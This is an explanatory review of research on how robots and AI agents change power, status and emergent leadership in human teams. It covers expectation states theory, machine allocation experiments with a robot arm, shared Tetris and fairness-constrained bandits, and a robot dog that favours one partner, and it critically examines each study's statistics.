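# How robots and AI agents change power and status within human teams

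## Power, status and hierarchy in a team

People who work in groups rank one another, sometimes by job title and sometimes without discussing it. The ranking affects who speaks, who gets resources and whose view settles a question. Robots and AI agents (AI systems that take actions or contribute to a task with some independence) now join these groups and can change the ranking. For example, in 2019 Tennent, Shen and Jung tested MicBot, a microphone-shaped robot that turned towards whoever was speaking and tried to bring in the member who had talked least by turning to face them. Although MicBot didn't speak, the members took part more evenly, according to *Interaction-Shaping Robotics* (Gillet, Vázquez and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robots that affect how others treat each other. In 2021, a robot in a word-guessing game got the quieter player to talk more using only its gaze.

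Power is control over things other people value, such as resources, tasks or outcomes. A laboratory head who decides who gets time on the microscope has power. Status is the respect and presumed competence that other members grant a person. A technician with no say over the microscope schedule may still have high status if everyone trusts her advice on how to prepare a sample. Authority is power that comes with a role and that others accept. Legitimacy is people's acceptance that a person or machine holds power rightly. Influence is an actual change in what another person thinks or does. Dominance is a controlling or assertive manner, which may or may not bring influence. When Li and colleagues (2015) showed people videos of a dominant and a submissive robot, viewers trusted the dominant one less. A hierarchy is a ranking of group members by power or status. It can be formal, like an organisation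 chart, or informal, like the order in which people defer to each other at a meeting.

### Where power comes from

Researchers have long disagreed about how power relates to influence, and *Power in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hou, Cheon and Jung, 2024) traces three definitions of power. Early social scientists equated power with influence: A has power over B when A changes what B does. Social psychologists later defined it as the capacity for influence, which means A can have power without using it. But under that definition, if B resolves to resist, A can no longer influence her and so has no power, leaving B with nothing to resist. A third definition, control over what B values, avoids this problem, because a manager who can withhold a bonus still has that control when an employee refuses to comply.

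The social psychologists Susan Fiske and Jennifer Berdahl (2007) linked the three ideas in a chain. A source of power gives someone the capacity to affect others, and that capacity may then produce an effect, which is influence. The technician's skill is a source of power because it enables her to change how her colleagues run an experiment, and she has influence when she actually changes it. Power does not always lead to influence, so a study that finds no influence has not shown that power was absent.

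In 1959, John French and Bertram Raven sorted the sources of power into five "bases". Three of them usually come with a position, and robots can hold all three. Legitimate power rests on a role that others recognise, as when people follow a robot's directions because it is the building's evacuation guide. Reward power rests on the ability to give people what they want. In a series of experiments, Hashemian and colleagues had robots offer participants money or a joke, and the rewards generally made the robots more persuasive. Coercive power rests on the ability to punish, and the evidence on it is mixed. Jois and Wagner (2021) found that people made more mistakes when a robot punished them, and complied less than when a human did. But Rea and colleagues (2021) found that people who trained with a rude robot coach thought it less friendly and exercised harder.

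The other two bases of power belong to the person or to the machine's design. Referent power comes from being liked or admired, and expert power from apparent skill or knowledge. Powers and Kiesler (2006) produced both in one robot. A short chin made it seem more sociable, a male voice made it seem more knowledgeable, and either feature made people more likely to take its advice. Lucas and colleagues (2018) found that the two bases can interfere with each other. Friendly conversation helped to repair trust after a robot's mistake but backfired when it came before the mistake.

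Listeners inferred competence from the robot's male voice, even though the voice gave no information about what the robot knew. They based the inference on their existing beliefs about men and women. Sociological research on human groups explains how such inferences turn into a ranking.

### Expectation states theory

Joseph Berger and fellow sociologists developed expectation states theory from the 1960s onward to explain why, in groups of nominal equals, a few members so quickly end up doing most of the talking and deciding. The theory covers groups, such as juries, that are trying to get something right and whose members think it proper to weigh everyone's contribution. It does not cover social gatherings such as a party among friends.

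Suppose one juror has a college degree and another left school at eighteen. The difference stands out because it separates the two and because their society values the degree more. Unless something marks the degree as irrelevant to the case, the jurors treat it as relevant and come to expect better contributions from the graduate, mostly without noticing. They ask him questions, leave pauses for him to speak, receive his suggestions more warmly and give way when they disagree. After an hour he has said more and won more arguments, which looks like proof of ability and makes his higher rank seem earned. Correll and Ridgeway, in *Expectation States Theory*, describe a loop in which shared beliefs about categories of people shape how individuals behave, and their behaviour recreates the inequality that the beliefs describe. Women, for instance, become less likely to emerge as leaders in work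 groups, which across many groups leaves fewer women in charge.

Berger's group gave the theory a number to predict. In the standard experiment two people sit in separate rooms and judge which of two patterns contains more white. The patterns are so alike that the choice is close to a coin toss. Each makes a first choice, sees what the partner supposedly chose, and then makes a final one. The experimenters fake most of the partner's choices so that the two disagree, and they count how often a person stays with the original answer. The prediction is

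P(S) = m + q(e_p − e_o)

where P(S) is the probability of staying. The term e_p is the competence that the group's beliefs assign to the person, e_o is the competence they assign to the other, and the difference between them is the person's expectation advantage. The constant m is the general tendency of people in that population to stick to their own answer, whoever is more able. The constant q measures how much expectations matter in the situation, and it rises when people care about getting the answer right.

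If m = 0.6, q = 0.1 and the higher-ranked partner has an advantage of 0.8, that partner keeps their answer with probability 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.68. The lower-ranked partner has an advantage of −0.8, so their probability is 0.6 − 0.08 = 0.52. Over 23 disagreements, the higher-ranked partner would keep about 16 answers and the lower-ranked partner about 12.

An advantage of 0.8 is fairly large, equivalent to between two and three general traits, such as education, in one person's favour. In the theory, each trait is a set of links between a person and success at the task, and shorter links count for more. A general trait typically supplies two links, with weights of about 0.136 and 0.054. Links that point the same way are combined by adding their weights and subtracting the product, so each extra link adds less. This gives about 0.18 for the person with the valued trait and −0.18 for the person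 without it, an advantage of about 0.37. Two such traits in the same person's favour raise the advantage to about 0.66.

*Seeing the Forest Through the Trees* (Thye and Kalkhoff, 2009) collected estimates from 28 experiments. The values of m ran from 0.50 to 0.79 and those of q from about 0.01 to 0.22, so 0.6 for m and 0.1 for q are ordinary. Compared with the original laboratory version of the experiment, q was lower in a version that ran on computers and higher in one that used video, so the effect of rank depends on the medium through which people meet. Some of the experiments also dropped many participants, in one case half of them, usually because they did not believe the set-up or did not care about the task. Thye and Kalkhoff found no sign that these exclusions changed q, but they were associated with lower estimates of m.

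One of the 28 was the 1972 experiment in which Berger, Cohen and Zelditch told enlisted Air Force personnel that their partner held a different military rank from their own. Rank has nothing to do with judging patterns, but it affected how willing participants were to stick with their own judgments. The effect was modest (q was about 0.06), and these participants were stubborn in general (m was 0.79, the highest in the collection).

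A ranking can also grow from a meaningless label. Walker, Webster and Bianchi (2011), in *Testing the spread of status value theory*, sorted women aged 18 to 20 into "S2" and "Q2" types, supposedly by which paintings they preferred. Some participants heard that earlier S2s had done well on an unrelated puzzle and earlier Q2s badly. Others heard that S2s tended to earn more degrees and higher salaries. Each woman then did the pattern task with a partner of the opposite type. Women with the favoured label kept their answer in 73% of disagreements in the first version and 68% in the second, compared with 56% in both versions for women with the other label. The formula, with m = 0.63 and q = 0.20, predicted each rate to within about two percentage points. The experiment had only 101 participants, and it did not test whether the new ranking would last or carry over to another task. If people come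 to link a label with good outcomes because someone told them to, a machine that hands out work or attention could plausibly create the link as well, through decisions that keep producing good outcomes for the same person.

Interpreting such results requires understanding p-values and effect sizes. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if no real difference existed. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. An effect size measures how big the difference is. Cohen's h is a common effect size for comparing two percentages, and values of about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are considered small, medium and large. The gap between 0.68 and 0.52 in the worked example has an h of about 0.33, and whether it would be statistically significant in an experiment depends largely on how many people take part.

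The same deference appears in text that AI language models generate. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, adapted the 1972 design to pairs of copies of one small OpenAI model. The copies rated how positive a film review was, saw each other's rating and could then revise their own. When Barkett labelled one copy a senior expert and team leader and the other a junior trainee, the junior copy moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior copy in 24% (p < 0.001). With equal labels, the rates were 44% and 43%. The label made almost no difference when Barkett paired the model with an older, weaker one and gave the weaker model the senior label. Each then moved towards the other's rating in about three quarters of trials. The models were already small and dated when the thesis appeared, and no people took part. Still, the result suggests that an AI agent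 told who is senior in a human team may not treat everyone's contributions alike.

### Rank in conversation

Rank affects how people talk in meetings. Members from whom the group expects more get more chances to speak, sound more confident, make more suggestions and hear more agreement. These differences in participation appear within minutes and then tend to persist. Lower-ranked members let others speak and are more likely to withhold bad news, because raising it means contradicting someone whose judgement the group presumes to be better. Nurses face an acute version of this problem when they see a physician about to make a mistake, and Taylor and colleagues (2019) designed a robot system specifically to help them challenge the physician. An assertive style does not always raise a member's status. Fragale (2006) found that assertive speakers gained more status than tentative ones in groups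 that needed little coordination, and less in groups that needed a lot.

Magee and Galinsky (2008) argue that hierarchy coordinates work, because people know who decides, and motivates people, because higher rank is worth having. Greer and Caruso (2007) linked unclear rankings to poorer coordination, and Groysberg and colleagues (2011) found that even groups of high performers did worse without clear differences in rank.

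The formula has no term for who is right, so whether a ranking of this kind helps depends on how well it tracks competence on the task at hand. Take the two partners who stay with their own answers with probabilities 0.68 and 0.52, and assume that exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. If the senior partner is right in 70% of disagreements, their final answers are correct about 53% of the time on average, compared with 50% for two partners who defer equally. If the senior partner is right in only 30%, the average is 47%. A ranking based on gender, accent or a meaningless label may favor the less competent partner, and it then does as much harm as an accurate ranking does good.

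Real teams probably lose more than this. The laboratory procedure shares both partners' first answers, so the junior partner always gets to disagree. In a meeting, a junior member who expects to lose an argument may never start it, which leaves the senior member with nothing to reconsider. A team could keep most of the benefit of a clear chain of command if its juniors spoke up anyway, so several designers have used robots to encourage juniors to speak without changing the chain of command.

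### Power over people and power among people

MicBot raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how much power a machine has over the people around it: whether they take its advice, obey it or accept it as a legitimate leader. The second is how the machine changes power among those people. Gillet and colleagues make the same distinction between a person's response to a robot and a change in how group members behave towards each other because of it.

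An experiment by Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues (2018) shows that a robot can affect both how people respond to it and how they talk to one another. Groups of three played a collaborative game with a robot that sometimes admitted to mistakes or to feeling discouraged. Some players answered the robot. Later in the game, players in these groups were also more likely to explain their own mistakes to one another than players whose robot had made only neutral remarks.

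A robot with little or no power can still change the ranking among team members by facing one person more than another, even if its designers didn't intend it. A robot that commands the whole team may leave that ranking unchanged if it treats everyone alike. Gillet and colleagues note that many robots change relations between people by accident. They also point out that researchers mostly measure effects within seconds or minutes of the robot's action, so it is much less clear how long a change in status lasts after the robot has gone.

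Research on robots had seldom examined power directly by April 2023, when Hou and colleagues searched the papers of the field's main conference, the ACM/IEEE International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction. The word "power" appeared in the title or abstract of 31 papers, but 15 of those used it in another sense, such as battery power or power wheelchairs, and only 4 used the concept of social power. Related concepts were more common, with 88 relevant papers on authority, 49 on status and 32 on dominance.

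Hou and colleagues argue that researchers have long studied robots' power under other names, since a robot's voice, height and politeness are all sources of power. Most of those studies linked a source directly to its effect and left out the capacity to influence people that connects the two, so related findings looked unrelated. The argument is persuasive up to a point, but a concept that applies to nearly every study of robot design risks explaining little about any one of them. The count also covers a single conference and predates most work on language models as teammates. Research on power among people is scarcer still. The most sustained series of experiments in the review, by Hashemian and colleagues, measured how well a robot persuaded the person in front of it. Among the studies that Hou and colleagues list as addressing power directly, only the nurses' robot was built to shift power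 from one group of people to another.

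## A robot arm and a game that share out work unequally

A machine that hands out parts, turns or tasks determines how much of the work each person controls. Machine allocation means a machine deciding who gets resources, turns, tasks or attention. *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior* (Claure, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives examples ranging from a robot arm handing over a tool to software that indicates which employee should get a raise. Robots can also favour someone through social signals such as gaze, but the experiments here use the simplest kind of favouritism, giving one person more than another.

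### The tower experiment

Jung, DiFranzo and colleagues (2018), in *Robot Assisted Tower Construction*, seated 124 people, mostly students, in pairs in front of a small industrial arm. Each pair had to build the tallest tower it could from 20 wooden blocks. In each round the arm put one block in front of one person, who had to place it before the next round began. Partners could talk and plan, but they couldn't pass blocks to each other. In 32 pairs each person got 10 blocks. In the other 30, the person on the right got 13 and the person on the left got 7. Seats were assigned at random.

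An experimenter told the pairs that the arm's software had learned from hundreds of earlier teams and would give each block to whoever could best help at that moment. To make the story convincing, the experimenter had participants lift blocks in front of a camera and recite a line of "Mary Had a Little Lamb", supposedly to calibrate the system. This was a Wizard of Oz experiment, in which a hidden person operates a machine that appears autonomous. The operator gave out the blocks in a fixed sequence that had nothing to do with building skill, but the cover story implied that the person who got the extra blocks was the better builder.

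Afterwards the participants rated their relationship with their partner on a seven-point scale, with questions such as whether the activity had made them trust the other person. Pairs with equal shares averaged 6.16 and pairs with unequal shares 5.65 (p = 0.006), a fairly large difference of about 0.73 standard deviations. Tower height didn't differ significantly (p = 0.11). Jung and colleagues write in their abstract that the distribution also affected perceptions of performance, but they report no measure of perceived performance to support this.

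Some of the ill feeling in unequal pairs may have come from money. Every pair was told it had earned an $8 bonus, which the experimenter split according to who had placed the blocks. Equal partners got $4 each, while unequal partners got $6 and $2, a 75/25 split of the pay for a 65/35 split of the blocks. Participants filled in the survey after they had been paid. Jung and colleagues also averaged the two partners' ratings, so the result doesn't show whether the person with 7 blocks, the person with 13 or both were unhappy.

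Video from the experiment gives some idea of how the discomfort arose. In one 19-second sequence, a woman holds out her hand for the next block and the arm gives it to the man beside her. She tenses and pulls her hand back, he grimaces, and they exchange smiles, apparently to smooth things over. Other participants looked for a reason behind the arm's choices. "Because of my gentleness I believe the robot chose me," wrote one who had received many blocks. The participant had treated an arbitrary allocation as evidence of ability. Expectation states theory predicts that this kind of inference will turn into a ranking, but the experiment didn't test whether partners then deferred to whoever got more blocks.

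Unequal treatment by a robot doesn't always have this effect. In an experiment covered in PsyPost's *New study shows that a robot's feedback can shape human relationships*, two people felt closer to each other when a small humanoid robot gave positive feedback and more distant when its feedback was consistently negative. Whether the robot treated them equally did not appear to be the main factor. This may be partly because feedback is easier to give unequally than blocks or money.

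### The shared Tetris experiment

Claure, Kim and colleagues studied the same problem online and paid everyone the same $4. They paired 232 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to play Tetris on a shared board. Only one player controlled each falling block, and between blocks a pop-up showed who would get the next one. In some pairs, each player got half the blocks. In the others, one randomly chosen player got 90% and the partner got 10%. Some pairs believed that another online worker was assigning the turns and others believed that an AI was, but an algorithm always did it. The study had a 2 × 3 design, combining the supposed allocator (human or AI) with the player's share of the blocks (fewer, equal or more).

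After at least five minutes of play, the players answered a survey. To measure closeness, they chose one of seven pictures in which a circle for themselves and a circle for the other person overlapped more and more. These are the averages that Claure and colleagues report:

| Measure | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 90% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to partner (1–7) | 2.73 | 3.57 | 3.47 |
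| Closeness to allocator (1–7) | 2.56 | 3.20 | 3.73 |
| Fairness of the shares (1–5) | 2.81 | 3.66 | 3.84 |
| Fairness of the process (1–5) | 2.80 | 3.41 | 3.47 |
| Own score per turn | 7.3 | 10.1 | 27.8 |

The unequal split mainly hurt how the player with fewer turns felt about the relationship. Players with 90% of the turns felt about as close to their partner as players with equal turns did, and thought the split at least as fair. They also underestimated their advantage, guessing on average that they had controlled 70% of the blocks. Their partners, who had controlled 10%, guessed 24%. In a real team, the member a machine favours may therefore be the last to notice a problem.

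Because chance picked the favoured player, prior skill can't explain the gap in scores. One explanation is that favoured players got more practice. Another is that a player who gets one block in ten has to fit it into someone else's plan and may rarely complete a row. Favoured players' scores also varied widely (standard deviation 49.9), so a few very good games could have raised their average.

Claure and colleagues give contradictory accounts of their result on dominance, which bears most directly on rank. Players rated their partner on 32 adjectives that yield scores for dominance and affiliation, or friendliness. According to the abstract and discussion, players who got 90% of the turns saw their partner as less dominant when they thought an AI was allocating the turns, but according to the list of contributions, they saw their partner as more dominant in that case.

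The results section doesn't settle the matter because it contradicts itself. According to the text, the partner seemed less dominant under a human allocator, which matches the regression coefficient (−2.81 for receiving more from a human). But the averages in the same sentence, 1.28 for a human allocator and −1.38 for an AI, show the opposite. If the two averages were swapped by mistake, the sentence makes sense, but then the abstract and discussion are wrong. The regression table also appears to contain a copying error, since its first three coefficients for dominance are identical to those for affiliation. At most, the paper supports the claim that the allocator's apparent identity may have changed how dominant a partner seemed, in an unknown direction.

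Claure (2024) later summed up the work in *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions*, writing that people who get more from a machine have "feelings of empowerment over their teammates", which is closer to the abstract's version. But neither the tower paper nor the Tetris paper reports a measure of empowerment, and seeing a partner as less dominant is different from feeling powerful oneself.

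### A bandit with a guaranteed minimum share

In practice, there is usually a reason to favour someone when allocating resources. If a factory robot brings parts to a fast worker and a slow one, favouring the fast one will get more engines built, at least at first. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that learns who performs better while guaranteeing everyone a minimum share.

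The algorithm builds on the multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces K slot machines, each with a fixed but unknown average payout, and has T pulls to spend. Each pull reveals only what that machine paid. To earn the most, the gambler has to divide the pulls between finding out which machine is best and using the one that looks best so far. The usual measure of failure is regret:

Regret = T·μ* − Σ μ(i_t)

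Here μ* is the average payout of the best machine, and μ(i_t) is the average payout of the machine the gambler chose on pull t. The formula sums over all the pulls. A gambler who always picks the best machine has zero regret. In a team, each player takes the place of a slot machine, each turn is a pull and the player's score is the payout.

A standard solution, the upper confidence bound rule, computes an index for each player and gives the next turn to the player with the highest:

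index = average score so far + 2√(ln T / n)

where n is the number of turns that player has had. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large for a player the allocator has rarely tried and shrinks with every turn they take. Suppose that in a 30-turn game, with scores scaled to run from 0 to 1, one player has averaged 0.50 over 10 turns and the other 0.45 over 8. Their indexes are 0.50 + 1.17 = 1.67 and 0.45 + 1.30 = 1.75. The next turn goes to the player with the lower average, about whom the allocator knows less.

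Over a long game, the rule nearly stops giving turns to a player who scores worse. To prevent this, Claure and colleagues set a minimum share v, divide the game into blocks of 1/v turns, and reserve one turn in each block for each player. The index decides the remaining turns. With two players and a minimum of 25%, each block has four turns. Player one gets the first, player two gets the third, and the second and fourth each go to whoever has the higher index. No player is ever more than one turn short of the promised share. A minimum of 33% leaves one turn in three for the index to decide, and a minimum of 50% leaves none.

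Claure and colleagues prove that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of turns, so the average loss per turn shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. But they count regret only on the free turns, and the team also loses points on the reserved turns. If one player scores 2 points less per turn than the other, guaranteeing that player 25% of 100 turns lowers the team's score by 50 points compared with always choosing the better player.

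They tried minimum shares of 25%, 33% and 50% on pairs of online players, 282 people in all. Each game had 30 turns. A turn lasted seven blocks, long enough that a player couldn't easily set up points for the partner to collect. The lower scorers in each pair trusted the system more with a 33% minimum than with 25% (p = 0.037). Their ratings of fairness didn't differ significantly between versions, although with a 25% minimum they thought their own share less fair than the higher scorers thought theirs. Team scores didn't differ significantly either, and the median was higher when the shares were more equal. The lower scorers tended to score less per turn when the minimum was smaller, perhaps because they put in less effort.

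These versions differed less than one would expect from the percentages. In pilot games, an algorithm with no minimum distributed the blocks much as the 25% version did, partly because the uncertainty bonus is so large in a short game. If one player's average is 0.2 higher than the other's, the rule without a minimum gives the weaker player about 12 of 30 turns, or 40%. With the same difference in skill, it gives the weaker player about 330 turns in a job with 3,000, or 11%. A minimum share would matter much more in the longer job than it did in the experiment.

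The timing of unfair treatment can matter as well as the total share. Claure's 2024 summary describes a later experiment with a Space Invaders game, in which the timing of a robot's unfair actions affected how players' judgments of fairness developed. The 2019 algorithm permits many schedules with the same minimum share, but its experiment tried only one schedule for each minimum.

### How a small lead grows

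The bandit model assumes that each player's skill is fixed, but in the 2019 games scores rose significantly over time in two of the three versions, mostly in the first half. When practice improves skill, an allocator that favours the better player also helps that player improve further.

In an invented example, Ana scores 11 points on her first turn and Ben scores 10. Each turn a player takes adds 0.1 points to their score on later turns. After these two trial turns, the allocator has 40 more to give out. To keep the arithmetic simple, it has no uncertainty bonus and always gives the next turn to the player with the higher average.

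| Minimum share | Ana's turns | Ben's turns | Gap in skill at the end | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 1 | 5.0 | 543 |
| 25% | 31 | 11 | 3.0 | 503 |
| 50% | 21 | 21 | 1.0 | 483 |

Without a minimum share of turns, Ben never plays again. Ana's score rises to 15.1 points a turn while his stays at 10.1, so the gap between them grows from one point to five. With a 25% minimum, the gap still grows, but more slowly, because Ana practises three times as much as Ben. With equal turns, the gap stays at one point.

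The early lead may come from luck rather than skill. Suppose Ana and Ben both start at 10, and Ana happens to get 11 on her first turn. Her average stays above Ben's, so she gets all 40 remaining turns and ends up four points better. Anyone who then looked at their scores would conclude that the allocator had chosen well. This resembles the loop that Correll and Ridgeway described among people, except that here the machine hands out the chances to perform, and its record of scores makes the outcome look objective.

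The loop can lower the team's score as well as harm Ben. Suppose he learns faster than Ana, gaining 0.5 points per turn to her 0.1. With a 25% minimum, his score overtakes hers after four blocks, or 16 turns, and an allocator that compared recent scores would start to give him more turns. With no minimum, he gets no second turn, so the allocator has no evidence that he can improve. Claure and colleagues suggest adapting existing bandit rules that use only recent turns. A follow-up, *Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Cuellar and colleagues, 2020), took account of the situation in which each turn occurs, and found this especially useful when people are better in some situations than in others. This lets a weaker player earn turns on merit, provided there is something that player does well.

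### Team score against equality

In the example, the 25% minimum lowers the team's score by 40 points (7%), and equal turns lower it by 60 (11%). Ana's greater skill doesn't account for all of that loss. If both players start at 10, giving one of them 41 turns and the other 1 scores 502 points, against 462 for an even split, because practice builds up faster when one person gets most of the turns.

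This may partly explain why unequal teams did better in the 2023 Tetris experiment, averaging 896 points to equal teams' 548, even though the favoured player was chosen at random. Claure gives much the same explanation in Lab Manager's *Tetris Reveals How People Respond to Unfair AI*, a Cornell University press release, saying that someone who gets 90% of the blocks will eventually play better than two average players who split them. Claure and colleagues also suggest that equal partners may have pursued conflicting strategies on the same board.

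The result is less solid than the averages suggest. In the regression, unequal teams scored about 194 points more than equal teams when players believed that an AI was allocating, and about 486 more when they believed that a person was. The first difference has a standard error of 175, so it could easily be chance, although Claure and colleagues mark it as highly significant. Each session also lasted until one player quit, which could happen any time after the first five minutes, and the analysis of team scores doesn't adjust for how long a pair played.

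The 2019 experiment found no such advantage, but its weaker players got at least a quarter of the turns, usually more, and had seven blocks at a time to carry out a plan. An extreme split probably helps most when work is hard to divide and extra practice keeps improving performance. If learning levels off quickly, the second person's early practice helps the team more than the first person's fiftieth turn. A team that gives one member most of the practice also suffers more when that member is away.

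In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (Chang, Baraka and colleagues, 2025), a simulated robot assigned easy and fiddly cookie-decorating work to a participant and a teammate. An efficient version maximised output, while a "fair" version tried to equalise how much each person contributed in work that matched their skills and preferences. In a test with six participants, teams completed about 19 cookies with the fair version, compared with 25 with the efficient one. Participants rated the fair version's overall fairness at 3.3 out of 7 and the efficient version's at 2.7, although the simulation had predicted a 7 for the fair version. The strongest members resented losing the work they did best. An earlier project, *Defining Fairness in Human-Robot Teams*, found that people hold two ideas of a fair split, one that assigns work by individual strengths and another that gives everyone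 the same mix of tasks.

Chang and colleagues then turned to equity theory, in which a split is fair when each person gets the same return on what they put in. They measured the return O by adding up how much a person liked the tasks they got, and the input I by adding up the person's skill scores. The unfairness of a split is then

F = O₁/I₁ − O₂/I₂

and the new robot maximised 0.7 × efficiency + 0.3 × (1 − |F|), with |F| rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In a test with seven participants, each of them the stronger member of the pair, the efficient robot gave the participant the easy cookies, at which both were best, in all eight rounds and the teammate in none. The new robot split them 4.4 to 3.6. Output fell by 11%, and participants rated the two robots about equally fair overall (4.9 and 5.0).

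These tests are too small to establish much, and every participant met the efficient robot first. The larger problem is that the "teammate" was a program that participants took for a person, so the tests include no opinions of the efficient robot from people it would have shut out of the easy work. Chang and colleagues leave open how the weaker team member, whose standing depends most on their measure, would see it.

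Their simulations suggest that a severe conflict between output and fairness is uncommon. Of 500,000 randomly generated teams, only about 7,100 (1.4%) showed a very large difference in fairness between the efficient and the original fair allocation. In about 40% of those, the fair version was at most 0.1 less efficient on a scale from 0 to 1. Real teams aren't generated at random, though, and if an allocator has already concentrated practice in one person, the team will increasingly resemble the cases in which a fair allocation is much less efficient.

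### A person or a machine as allocator

In the shared Tetris experiment, whether players thought a person or an AI was handing out the turns made no detectable difference to fairness or closeness. According to the press release, players with fewer turns found their partner less likable in both cases. The paper supports the weaker claim that they felt less close, because ratings of the partner's friendliness didn't differ significantly. Tetris is a highly mechanical task, and Claure and colleagues point out that their result matches one part of an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee (2018). In that study, people judged human and algorithmic decisions equally fair for mechanical tasks, but preferred human judgment for tasks that seemed to call for it.

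People may still judge each other differently when a machine, rather than a person, does the allocating. Claure and colleagues suggest that if players take a machine to be objective, they may suspect that a partner who gets little from it is less capable. They could put a human allocator's choice down to friendship or whim. One player's comments on the 2019 game fit this idea. The player felt that "the more competent player was given more turns" and said this made sense but was also why it felt unfair. The idea remains a conjecture, because the only evidence on how the allocator's identity affects views of a partner is the dominance result, whose direction is unknown.

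A machine's choices may also have more effect because teams are willing to let it choose. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2015), Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues found that an autonomous robot allocated tasks better than a human worker, and that people preferred to give it control. But a team can be content with an efficient allocator even as its decisions change the ranking among members, for instance when one of them gradually loses chances to improve.

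## Robots that favour one person: a robot dog and a debate moderator

A robot can favour someone without giving them more blocks or turns, for instance by walking up to one person and not the other. In *Raising Stars*, Carsenti, Manor and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is enough to turn one of two strangers into an emergent leader, someone the group comes to accept as leader though nobody appointed them. Research on human teams had found that people are more likely to become leaders in this way when their teammates like them, and Carsenti and colleagues wanted to know whether a robot that seemed to like someone would have the same effect.

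### The robot dog experiment

They recruited 40 same-gender pairs of strangers, aged about 25 on average. Each pair stood side by side in an open area outside a university building. A researcher told them that a robotic dog would join their team, then walked out of sight. The 15-kilogram dog came up to them, stopped about 65 centimetres away and nodded by tipping up its front end twice. In 20 pairs it nodded to one randomly chosen partner and then stood beside that person. In the other 20 it nodded to both and stood between them.

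The researcher then returned and explained the task. The pair had to decode a four-word sentence written in unfamiliar symbols, using a key spread over 12 cubes around the area, only half of which were useful. A single sheet with the coded sentence lay on the ground behind the partners, equally far from both. They had to pick up the sheet, agree on a plan and explain it to the dog, which searched alongside them. Nobody asked them to choose a leader, and the dog showed no further preference.

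Like the tower experiment, this was a Wizard of Oz experiment, in which a researcher steered the dog by remote control. The dog could therefore follow whatever plan a pair came up with, and it always searched accurately. This let Carsenti and colleagues study people's reactions without first building a dog that could do these things on its own. However, the operator knew which partner the dog had favoured and kept steering it during the search, so small differences in how it moved could have unintentionally prolonged the preference.

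| Measure | Favoured partner | Unfavoured partner | Equally treated partners | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own leadership (1–6) | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.2 and 4.4 | 0.032 |
| Own responsibility (1–10) | 7.1 | 5.4 | 6.7 and 6.4 | 0.048 |
| Seconds managing the task sheet | 337 | 170 | 176 and 230 | 0.019 |
| Pairs in which this person picked up the sheet | 15 | 5 | 9 and 11 | 0.05 |

On all four measures, the gap between partners was wider in pairs with a favourite than in pairs without one. Each p-value is for this comparison.

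The ratings measure only how people saw themselves, but emergent leadership also requires acceptance by others. The interviews give some evidence of that acceptance. Of the 20 favoured partners, 12 described themselves as the leader, and 11 of the 20 unfavoured partners described the other person as the leader. Seven in each group said they had shared the lead. In the equally treated pairs, 22 of 40 people described shared leadership.

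Compared with the equally treated pairs, favoured partners' sense of responsibility was about half a point higher, and unfavoured partners' was more than a point lower. But time spent on the sheet rose a lot for favoured partners and fell only slightly for unfavoured ones. Another project from the same laboratory may explain why people step back. Hadas Erel, who took part in both projects, described it in NoCamels' *Friend or Foe* (2023). People spent two minutes telling a robot about their plans while it either leaned in and nodded or turned to the wall. Those it ignored were less interested afterwards in trying new foods or meeting new people.

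Some unfavoured partners resented the dog favouring the other person. "Honestly, it pissed me off," said one man, who had wanted the dog to stand between them. A favoured man compared it to a wingman. Ten of the 20 unfavoured partners and 4 of the 20 favoured ones described the teamwork negatively. In the equally treated pairs, 1 of the 38 people who discussed teamwork did so. This difference, 14 of 40 against 1 of 38, is large (Cohen's h is about 0.9) and is less likely to be due to chance than any of the leadership results.

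### How well the evidence holds up

All four p-values in the table are fairly close to the conventional threshold of 0.05. The one for picking up the sheet is 0.053 before rounding, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 0.11. But comparing against the equally treated pairs is stricter than necessary, because the partners in those pairs differed only by a random label, so an even split is already expected. A better test is whether 15 out of 20 differs from an even split, which gives a p-value of about 0.04.

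The four results also support one another less than they seem to. Whoever picks up the sheet will probably hold it longer, feel more responsible and remember having led. If so, much of the evidence depends on who picks up the sheet at the start of the task.

Another weakness is that the analysis treats the 80 participants as independent, although each shared a single sheet with a partner and only one of them could hold it at a time. If the correlation between partners' times was more negative than about −0.4, the p-value of 0.019 would rise above 0.05. The times also varied far more than the paper reports. Carsenti and colleagues list standard deviations of 38 to 54 seconds, but these match their test result only if they are actually standard errors, which measure uncertainty in an average. In that case, the standard deviation was about 200 seconds, and many unfavoured partners must have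 managed the sheet for longer than many favoured ones.

It is also unclear whether the dog's apparent liking caused the effect. When the dog stood beside the favoured partner, that person was in the middle of the team, between the dog and the other person. Carsenti and colleagues argue that the middle position didn't make someone a leader, because people didn't see the dog as the leader when it stood there. But people may never have considered a robot dog for the role, so this is a weak test. The favoured partner was also closest to the dog just before the pair had to explain their plan to it, which may have made that person the natural one to speak. A study could separate liking from position by having the dog nod to one person and then stand between the two.

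Carsenti and colleagues didn't measure how well the teams performed. In pairs with a favourite, the two partners managed the sheet for a combined average of 507 seconds, compared with 406 seconds in the other pairs. The task ended when a pair cracked the code, so the pairs with a favourite may have been slower, or they may have put the sheet down less often.

### A useful leader or an arbitrary one

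Carsenti and colleagues see the dog as a way to encourage informal leadership, which earlier research links to trust, cohesion and commitment to the team's goals. Many teams have no informal leader, and an outsider can appoint a leader but can't make teammates accept one. A robot that belongs to the team might help a leader emerge among the members. They suggest using it where strangers have to organise themselves quickly, as in rescue work or an urgent meeting of experts. They also suggest that a sports team could do an activity with the robot before its captain takes over, so that the players accept the captain more readily.

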